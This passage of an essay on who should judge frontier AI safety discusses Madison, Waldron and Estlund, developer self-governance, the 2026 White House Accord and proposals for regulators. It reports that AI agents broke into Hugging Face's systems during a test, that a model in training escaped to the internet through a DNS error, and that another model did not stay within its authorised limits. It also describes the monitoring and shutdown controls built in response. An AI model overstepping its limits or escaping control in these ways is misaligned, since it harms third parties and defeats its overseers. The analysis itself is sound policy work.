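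Madison does not want the departments to be equal or wholly separate. Judges need special qualifications, so he would choose them by whatever method best secures those, and he relies on permanent tenure to make them independent of whoever appointed them. Because an elected legislature tends to dominate, he would split it into two chambers elected in different ways. He also doubts that an absolute veto would be enough to protect the executive, who might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A safety agency whose only power was to ban a model outright could similarly hesitate to act on moderate risks because a ban is so drastic.

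The American system adds a second division, between the federal government and the states, so that each level can check the other. Madison also fears that a majority will oppress a minority. To prevent this, he prefers a large republic with so many different interests that an unjust majority is hard to assemble. He calls another protection, a ruler independent of society such as a hereditary king, precarious because that ruler may side with the majority or turn against everybody.

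Federalist No. 51 gives a better answer to Hobbes than Locke's appeal to the people, because it gives named officials specific powers to use before a crisis. But this works only while the officials' ambitions conflict. If the president, the legislature and the regulators all expect to gain from a national lead in AI, they may approve the same risky release for the same reason. Dividing power between federal and state governments also didn't settle whether a state could leave the Union, and it took the Civil War to decide that, as Hobbes would have predicted.

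Madison's checks mainly make it harder for government to act, which protects people from government. Whether they also protect people from a company's product depends on what happens when the departments disagree. If a developer may release a model unless the departments agree to stop it, a deadlock allows the release, whereas if they must all approve the model first, a deadlock blocks it. Somebody has to choose that default, and the argument for checks doesn't support either choice over the other.

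### Waldron on common decisions

Locke and Madison worry mostly about rulers who act in bad faith. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), begins with people who are sincere and still cannot agree. In what he calls the circumstances of politics, the members of a group need a common decision on some matter but disagree about what it should be. Both conditions are necessary, because people who agreed would have nothing to vote on, and people who needed no common decision could each act on their own view.

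People need to share one limit on dangerous AI abilities, though they may still disagree about what it should be after hearing all the evidence. A strict limit cannot protect one person if her neighbour lives under a lax one and an attacker could use the neighbour's preferred model to cut off the electricity to both houses.

Up to this point Waldron is close to Hobbes, who also thought that people must act together before they agree. They differ over how to choose. A monarch or a coin toss could supply a common decision, but Waldron defends majority voting because it gives each person's view some weight, and equal weight. It also lets the losers keep saying that the majority is wrong, and nobody has to pretend that the disagreement was a mistake or that a consensus exists.

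Waldron argues that, in a society with working democratic institutions, courts should not be able to strike down legislation for violating rights. Supreme court judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote, so giving them the question only reduces the number of voters. Waldron would divide the decision equally among citizens, through their representatives, and then leave it with the legislature. Supporters of a plural process may not welcome his argument, because it supports giving the last word on AI safety to an elected assembly, which would be a single authority.

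Equal votes are also harder to justify when people face unequal danger. A town beside a chemical plant has more to lose from a cyberattack than a town far away, and people in other countries may face the same attack without having a vote. Waldron's reason for counting everyone equally is strongest when a decision affects everyone to a similar degree.

### Estlund on expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others does not entitle anyone to rule. If he is right, experts should not get to decide how safe an AI system must be merely because risk estimates seem to be a matter for experts. Estlund divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know those answers better than others do, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He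 is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. A guest may know better than I do what I should eat, for example, but that does not give him the right to order my dinner. Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund argues that expertise does not confer authority, even when the stakes are high, because power over others requires a justification acceptable to every qualified (roughly, every reasonable) point of view. People can reasonably doubt any proposed list of experts. They may suspect that the group has unidentified biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good. This suspicion is easy to understand in AI, where many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

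He does not think fairness is enough either, since a coin toss is fair. He wants a procedure that people can accept without first agreeing on who is wise, and that also tends to do better than chance. A jury is his model. Its verdict binds even when it is mistaken, because the trial was a reasonable way to look for the truth. (How well groups judge is a separate empirical matter.)

The argument depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If that group includes everyone who distrusts scientists, no use of expertise will pass, and if it includes only people who accept standard methods of risk assessment, the experts may get most of their power back. Emergencies also complicate the argument. Estlund thinks a passenger may be bound to obey a flight attendant who gives orders after a crash, even without having agreed to do so. Someone who believes that AI is close to causing a catastrophe could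 say that the engineers are in the flight attendant's position. But the passenger can see that there has been a crash, while reasonable people disagree about whether there is an AI emergency.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, uses a similar test in its scale for rating legitimacy. The highest grade requires authorisation through a deliberative legislative process, with reasons that people of different worldviews could accept. The lowest grade goes to private actors who exercise something like governmental power without answering to the people affected.

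### The case for democratic AI values

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) apply this debate to the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour. They ask whether moral experts and theories or the people affected should determine the rules, and they call the first approach epistocratic and the second democratic.

Reasonable people disagree about what an AI system should do, whether such questions have correct answers, and how anyone could find them. If we were certain that a rule was right, we could justify imposing it by showing that it was right. Without that certainty, we face what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Advocates of democracy hope to fill this gap through politics, on the grounds that a rule may bind people because they had a say in it.

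One way to defend this is by its results, since people may know their own interests better than experts do. The paper replies that voters sometimes seem to act against their interests, and that democrats would have to show that their own procedures avoid the biases they attribute to experts. It gives more space to the claim that imposing rules without a democratic procedure is wrong in itself because it coerces people. For that claim to favour democracy, four things must be true:

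1. The rules built into an AI system can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. An epistocratic approach cannot prevent the wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. Its designers coerce the user only if she has no reasonable way to get meat without it. If she can use another assistant or go to the shop, she is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. The second claim assumes that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. That is itself a moral claim, and the people making it have just stressed how uncertain moral claims are. They can reply that we are more certain of some moral claims than of others, but their argument is incomplete without that reply.

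The third claim faces two objections. First, democratic procedures rest on values such as equality and inclusion, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. Supporters of these procedures would then have to justify them before using them to justify anything else. Second, if people disagree deeply, the rules they can all accept may be a "lowest common normative denominator", too weak to regulate the system. Stricter rules would again have to be imposed on people who don't accept them.

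On the fourth claim, experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among AI systems with different values. They could also use a method designed for moral uncertainty, which weights each moral theory by its plausibility and picks the action with the highest weighted score. The paper does not show that either solution works, but it puts the burden on democrats to explain why both fail. It concludes that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggests combining expert judgement with input from the people affected and safeguards against AI monopolies. It leaves open who should make which parts of the decision.

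*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms and that a legitimate process can produce a bad rule. Even so, people who disagree about which rules are good need a way to decide.

### From AI values to safety levels

The 2025 paper is about an AI system's values, and parts of its argument change when applied to how safe the system must be. One difference is that a safety decision is partly a question of fact. The justificatory gap is narrower for the estimate of risk, and better evidence could close it, but for the acceptable level of risk the gap is as wide as it is for AI values.

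Choice among competing systems also fails to protect bystanders, whose safety depends on the most dangerous system available. A user who dislikes one assistant's values can switch to another, but a hospital patient cannot escape a cyberattack by choosing a safer chatbot. If nine developers keep to a strict limit and a tenth does not, the patient is still exposed to the tenth developer's model.

Coercion is easier to show when a limit is strict. A government that bans a model leaves nobody free to buy it elsewhere, so the first of the four claims clearly holds. Under a lax limit, the person exposed to the danger may still be free to do as she likes. To object on her behalf, we need the further principle that people should not impose serious risks on others without giving them a say. Many people will accept this principle, but it does not follow from the argument about coercion. If we accept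 it, strict and lax limits both impose something on someone, so neither is a neutral default.

The worry about the lowest common denominator is less serious, because acceptable risk is a quantity and people can compromise on quantities. Suppose three voters would accept yearly risks of a certain disaster of up to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. All three agree only on forbidding risks above 1 in 10,000, the weakest limit. If each voter prefers limits closer to her own, 1 in 100,000 beats either of the others by two votes to one. Voting therefore sets a stricter limit than unanimity would. The other two voters must still live under a limit they reject, so the vote needs a justification such as Waldron's.

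These differences suggest that experts should estimate the risk and that the people affected, or their representatives, should decide how much risk is acceptable, though the two tasks overlap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk as unsolved and names affected members of the public among those who should work on it, alongside developers, standards bodies and researchers. It does not include the public when it asks how to trade off competing aims in a deployment decision. If the arguments about value are right, this omission is strange, because such trade-offs are largely value judgements. Experiments with citizens can test how well the public handles these trade-offs.

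### A share in the decision and the last word

These arguments support the claim that people who will bear a risk from an AI system, or lose something because of a safety rule, are entitled to a part in deciding how safe the system must be. Someone else's greater knowledge is not enough to override that entitlement. This rules out Hobbes's unaccountable sovereign and counts against any final judge with a large stake in the outcome.

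People can have a claim to a share in the decision even if one body has the last word. Locke lets the legislature act as umpire in ordinary disputes, and says in section 243 that its power cannot return to the people while the government lasts, unless the legislature has a fixed term or forfeits their trust. Waldron wants an elected assembly to have the final say. A single assembly could satisfy the claim to a share if every citizen had an equal vote in choosing its members and it heard experts before setting a binding safety limit.

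Anyone who argues that no single body should have the final say would have to show either that elections and fixed laws cannot make such a body safe enough to trust, or that its mistakes would do more harm than the deadlocks of a divided system. Madison comes closest, because he distrusts even an elected legislature. But his argument depends on predictions about how officials behave, so it has to be tested against the bodies that would judge AI safety.

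## Developers judging their own systems

The companies that build frontier models have so far made most of the decisions about how safe those models must be. Locke would say they are judging in their own case. Their defenders can answer that nobody else knows the models as well, can act as quickly or has as much to lose from a mistake.

A developer can inspect everything about its own model. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations assess its systems, it offered them saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's staff have access to all of this from the start.

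A developer can also act fast. Since August, OpenAI has aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring system detects suspicious activity by a model. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety post. By comparison, the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior federal officials that President Trump announced in October, has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

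Developers also suffer from their own mistakes. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A company whose model caused a disaster would also lose customers and staff. Developers pay for precautions too, such as the new monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Because they bear both the harm and the expense, they have a reason to look for safeguards that work without wasting money.

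Speed is a good reason to let developers stop a dangerous experiment, but a release can usually wait until an outsider has been consulted. A developer's knowledge helps it estimate the risk but, as Estlund's argument implies, gives it no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. The argument from cost weakens as the possible harm grows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so once its losses reach that amount, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Legal costs also depend on a court or state official who can judge the developer's conduct afterwards, so the developer is not the only judge even under this argument.

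### How OpenAI decided on Astra

OpenAI decided which dangers to measure, and where the thresholds lay, long before anyone tested GPT-6 Astra. The April 2025 version of its framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how each ability could lead to harm.

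OpenAI's staff ran the first tests. In August, when the results suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). These outside evaluators could supply evidence but have no vote under the framework.

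The framework did not yet specify which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them. By the middle of August, some of Astra's training and testing met OpenAI's new security requirements, while much of the rest remained paused until it could move to more secure systems. Whether this satisfied the requirement to halt depends on whether the new requirements were strict enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI both wrote them and judged that it had met them. It was also rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An outside judge would be most useful in this situation, because the old rules didn't specify which safeguards were enough. This is true even though a defender could fairly argue that nobody can write detailed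 safeguards for an ability that no model has yet had.

OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members at its 2024 relaunch were a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer, according to OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*. The committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The company's first framework, from 2023, already let the full board reverse release decisions made by chief executive Sam Altman and his leadership team, according to The Edge Singapore.

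Madison's test is whether the committee has the means and the motive to resist. It has a strong formal power, and its members have careers outside OpenAI. But the company's leaders brief it on the safety tests, so it learns about a model largely from the people whose decision it is supposed to check. Its members also sit on the board of a company that earns money by releasing models. The committee is a real check on the chief executive, but it constrains the company as a whole much less.

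### The record in 2026

Developers showed some restraint in 2026. Anthropic decided in the spring to withhold Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. The company said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

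OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back. The company now asks for a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence about the model's behaviour, during training as well as before release, and accepts that this will slow its releases. Anthropic's pause at the end of November was similar.

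In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic made the change publicly and gave a reason for it, but the change is still evidence against letting developers judge their own systems, because it showed that a developer who writes the rules can remove the most burdensome one.

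The summer's incidents are more damaging to the case for self-judgement, because they happened during the tests developers use to judge their systems. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

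OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly. But on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

These events weaken the argument that developers should judge their own systems because they know them best. The developer could see everything in its laboratory, yet Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, announced it first, and another escape followed within weeks of the new controls. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and a review that began just before release would have come too late to protect it.

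It is harder to say how much credit companies deserve for the pauses. A company that wanted only to release models quickly would not have shelved a finished one. But most of the pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result, and each company decided for itself when its pause had lasted long enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether 11 days was the right length. They also hear mainly about the models that companies withhold. If a company releases a model after a careless assessment and nothing goes wrong, the decision looks the same as a good one.

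### Why a cautious developer may still loosen its rules

Even a company that wants stricter rules has to think about its rivals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers underinvest in preparing for AI failures because everyone shares the benefits, while the costs fall on whoever slows down, limits a release or pays for emergency capacity. Developers are instead rewarded for speed and market share. Mengesha is writing about what happens after prevention fails, but the same incentives apply to safeguards before release.

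Suppose two developers each choose between strict and loose rules. Strict rules delay a release, and loose rules raise the chance of an accident that would hurt both companies. Each developer might score the outcomes like this:

| | Rival keeps strict rules | Rival loosens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **I keep strict rules** | 4 | 1 |
| **I loosen my rules** | 3 | 2 |

If a company's rival is strict, the company does best by being strict too, with an illustrative payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the rival is loose, staying strict would delay the company and still leave it exposed to the danger, so it does better by loosening its rules too. Both companies would prefer to be strict together, but neither can bind the other, and either could break a promise to be strict.

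Each developer's choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that it thinks its rival will stay strict. Strict rules give the developer an average score of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Loose rules give it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Strict rules score higher only when *p* is above one half. Trust is harder to sustain with more rivals. If one loose company is enough to spoil the result, and each of nine rivals is independently 90% likely to stay strict, the chance that all nine do so is only about 39%.

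Doubt about the danger itself can have the same effect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which participants together had to invest enough to avoid a catastrophic threshold. When they were unsure where the threshold was or what would happen if they crossed it, investment collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are and don't know how their rivals would respond to reaching one.

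Suppose that beating a strict rival to market is worth 5 instead of 3. Each developer then does better by loosening its rules, whatever the rival does, and the two are in the same prisoner's dilemma as Hobbes's armed neighbours. Letting each developer reliably see what the other is doing may be enough to keep both careful when the payoff is 3. When it is 5, a developer that sees its rival being careful has all the more reason to race ahead, so only a penalty or a binding rule will help.

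Developers' statements and actions fit the first version fairly well. Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of new models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI has asked for international standards partly to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Anthropic's February policy follows the pattern in the table, since its restraint depends on the position of competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

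Such statements are weak evidence, however, because a company in the second version would also say it wanted rules for everybody. The unilateral pauses are better evidence, since no company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would slow down alone. They also show that the table leaves out a company's circumstances. A company with a long lead loses little by waiting, and one that has just had a serious accident may lose more by continuing than by pausing.

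### Private judgement under a government

Developers who set their own rules exercise what Hobbes called private judgement. A careful company cannot be sure its rivals' promises are sincere, so, like Hobbes's honest man, it has reason to prepare for the worst.

But developers are already subject to governments. Hobbes's people had to create a power that could bind them all, whereas Congress could bind OpenAI and Anthropic with an ordinary statute, and California is already suing one of them. American developers judge their own safety largely because the law lets them, and Hobbes would count this as a liberty that the sovereign can withdraw. His argument against private judgement is therefore a reason for existing governments to set common rules, which doesn't require a new sovereign. The argument applies more directly to developers in different countries, who share no government.

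Fear for their own safety also gives developers less reason to be careful than it gives people in the condition of nature, who are likely to suffer personally if they misjudge a danger. When a developer misjudges one, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

### What experts expected of outside thresholds

A government could start by setting risk thresholds itself instead of leaving them to developers. This idea had official support at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to do so too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

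Three months later Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents rated whether each of 27 measures would be effective against four kinds of risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

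One of the measures was a red line set by a third party, such as a regulator or a standards organisation. If a model crossed it, the developer would have to stop development and deployment immediately. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would be effective, depending on the kind of risk, and 97% considered it technically feasible.

The figures of 51% to 78% don't show how many respondents wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading them as endorsements, since someone can think a measure is effective but oppose it because of its cost. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, but much of the dispute is about whether such a regulator exists. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of the people invited, so the survey included few of the people most likely to defend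 the developers' judgement.

Experts rated internal arrangements about as highly as outside thresholds. Between 59% and 79% thought that board risk committees, chief risk officers and similar structures would be effective. The survey therefore gives little evidence that experts trusted outside thresholds more than good internal governance. Third-party audits before release had more support. Between 62% and 87% expected them to be effective, and almost two-thirds put them among their ten measures. In written comments, several experts worried that companies assessing themselves would be biased towards release.

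### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose to leave the main decisions with the developers and ask them to organise their own checks. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text printed by The Western Journal in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each signatory promised four layers of control:

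1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
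4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves. They promised audits but did not name a level of risk at which a company must stop, so each company's board still makes the final judgment about its own safety.

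The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and its text acknowledges that lawmakers might later make its steps law. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring contrast the accord with the administration's June order on voluntary government review and see a shift towards what the president called "self-policing".

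An arrangement like this could help if developers mainly lack trust in one another, because an auditor can confirm that a rival is keeping its word. But the auditor's reports go to the audited company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to share them with competitors or the public. The accord helps even less if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

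OpenAI went further than the accord required. In November it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first outside assessors, cited the accord as one reason, and spoke of public reporting on their work. At a meeting on 3 December, officials gave the signatories until 31 December to hire auditors and form their internal teams, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by that day to review compliance, so the first formal finding on whether a company has kept the accord will come from members of its own board.

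## One public authority with the power to block a model

Under the White House Accord, each developer's board still decides whether its models are safe enough. Some people, including the head of one leading developer, want a public authority that could block a release over the company's objection. American proposals in 2026 took three forms: a regulator like the one for aviation, a system of federal charters, and the president's judgement. They differ in who sets the standard, who tests the model, who can block it and who hears an appeal.

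### A regulator modelled on aviation

On 10 June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release or reverse it. Until then, Anthropic had supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, but not to pass any outside test. Amodei argues that disclosure is no longer enough, because Mythos Preview showed that frontier models can threaten the financial system, infrastructure and national security. He compares them to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

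Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out rules that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would address four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Each developer would still write its own safety framework, test its own models and report on its overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish its own view. A government agency might eventually take over the evaluator's role.

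In one version of the plan, the agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several restraints on this power as options that lawmakers can combine. The agency might have to ask a court to impose the penalty. It might have to base its decision only on the four listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could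 challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure.

This power would be weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval, and the agency has to find a violation before it can intervene, so any delay leaves the developer free to release it. If lawmakers also stopped the agency from using its own estimate of risk, it could do nothing about a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. The acceptable level of risk depends on the meaning of "significant". The evaluator would interpret that word first, and a court would have the final say rather than the agency.

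According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and critics were sure to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds exempt small rivals, which partly answers that charge, but a company with a large safety staff can still bear the cost more easily than one that has just crossed the threshold. Anthropic also asked for more than its main competitor, OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's framework with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

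### Federal charters

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, proposed a much stronger authority on 1 October. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, and companies that broke its terms or endangered the public would have to close, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The proposal combines a charter like those for national banks with testing like that required by the government for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

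Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a bill under which Congress would decide whether to charter AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide for smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to show in an isolated government facility that the system was safe, and then obtain federal approval. Officials and certified non-profit groups could keep testing the system after its release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Jayapal's office calls this shutdown power a "government-controlled kill switch", according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

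When a public authority must approve a model before release, a delay in its decision keeps the model off the market. Jayapal's office argues that AI can do harm too quickly for later enforcement to stop it, and that fines neither repair the damage nor reliably deter companies from repeating it. That is a good reason to require approval in advance when the harm is a cyberattack on a hospital, because recalling the model afterwards would not help the patients.

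But the charter would regulate much more than dangerous models. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, could not run a search engine or social network, and would have to put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal confirmed Amazon's cloud business would have to choose between its infrastructure and its AI systems. She thinks the various harms of AI share a cause in the industry's structure and its pursuit of profit, so it makes sense to treat them together. The drawback is that officials could threaten to close a company in a dispute over wages or data, even if its models were safe. Amodei's limit of four dangers avoids that problem.

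Lawmakers also don't usually judge companies one at a time. Locke trusted assemblies because their members have to live under the laws they make, but lawmakers don't have to live under a decision about one company's charter. A company that needed a hostile Congress to renew its charter would have a strong reason to please lawmakers in ways unrelated to safety.

Jayapal's plan is still a framework, not a bill, and it does not define "AI company". Broadband Breakfast's summary includes no special appeals body, so a company that lost its charter would presumably have to go to the ordinary courts. Charter fees would fund the new authority. They would be a more secure source of money than the small budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, but they would make the authority's income depend on the companies it licensed.

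### The president's own judgement

In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Taken as a proposal, this is a third design, in which officials who answer to the president decide when a model is too dangerous and use whatever legal powers they already have to stop it.

Giving one public authority the power to block a model has some advantages. A president can act within hours, sees intelligence that no developer or private evaluator sees, and can overrule departments that disagree. Voters also know whom to blame. Hobbes wanted one body to have final authority for similar reasons.

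Elections are a poor check on a single model release, however, because voters judge a president every four years on everything. They also cannot vote Trump out, since the Constitution already bars him from being elected a third time. The power to block a model would then pass to the next president, who might not be strong and smart.

| | Aviation-style regulator | Federal charters | President's judgement |
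|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | Congress names four dangers; developers write their own frameworks | Congress and a new charter authority | Officials who answer to the president |
| **Who tests** | The developer, then an independent evaluator or a government agency | Government facilities, with certified non-profits testing systems in use | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees |
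| **Who blocks** | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The government by refusing approval; inspectors by ordering a shutdown | Departments, using existing powers such as export controls |
| **Who hears appeals** | Courts, on a fast track | No special body in the published summary | Courts, under general law |

### A single state-run project

Some people would go further and have the government build the most powerful systems itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running such a project and argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence.

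The argument for a single national project is that developers loosen their rules partly because they fear a rival will do so first, and the project would have no domestic rival. It would also need no customers, so a pause would cost it no revenue. It could guard its models as closely as the military guards weapons, and officials could stop it through one chain of command, without a lawsuit or a negotiation. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft and might then need stricter rules than he has proposed, which might make such drastic measures look more reasonable. But he does not call for a national project, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI.

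A national project would still compete with other countries, perhaps more fiercely than companies do. It would also make the government the judge of its own models' safety. When OpenAI's agents escaped its control, California's attorney general could sue the company. If a secret government project had a similar accident, the people who knew about it would work for the project or for the officials in charge of it. The case for a state project is therefore strongest if theft and racing are much more dangerous than the government's own mistakes.

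### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government blocked Claude Fable 5, the clearest example so far of officials blocking a model without a law written for the purpose. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block a request if it looks like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*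 (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

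The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. The shutdown came three days after launch and withdrew a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

#### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis at the time. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

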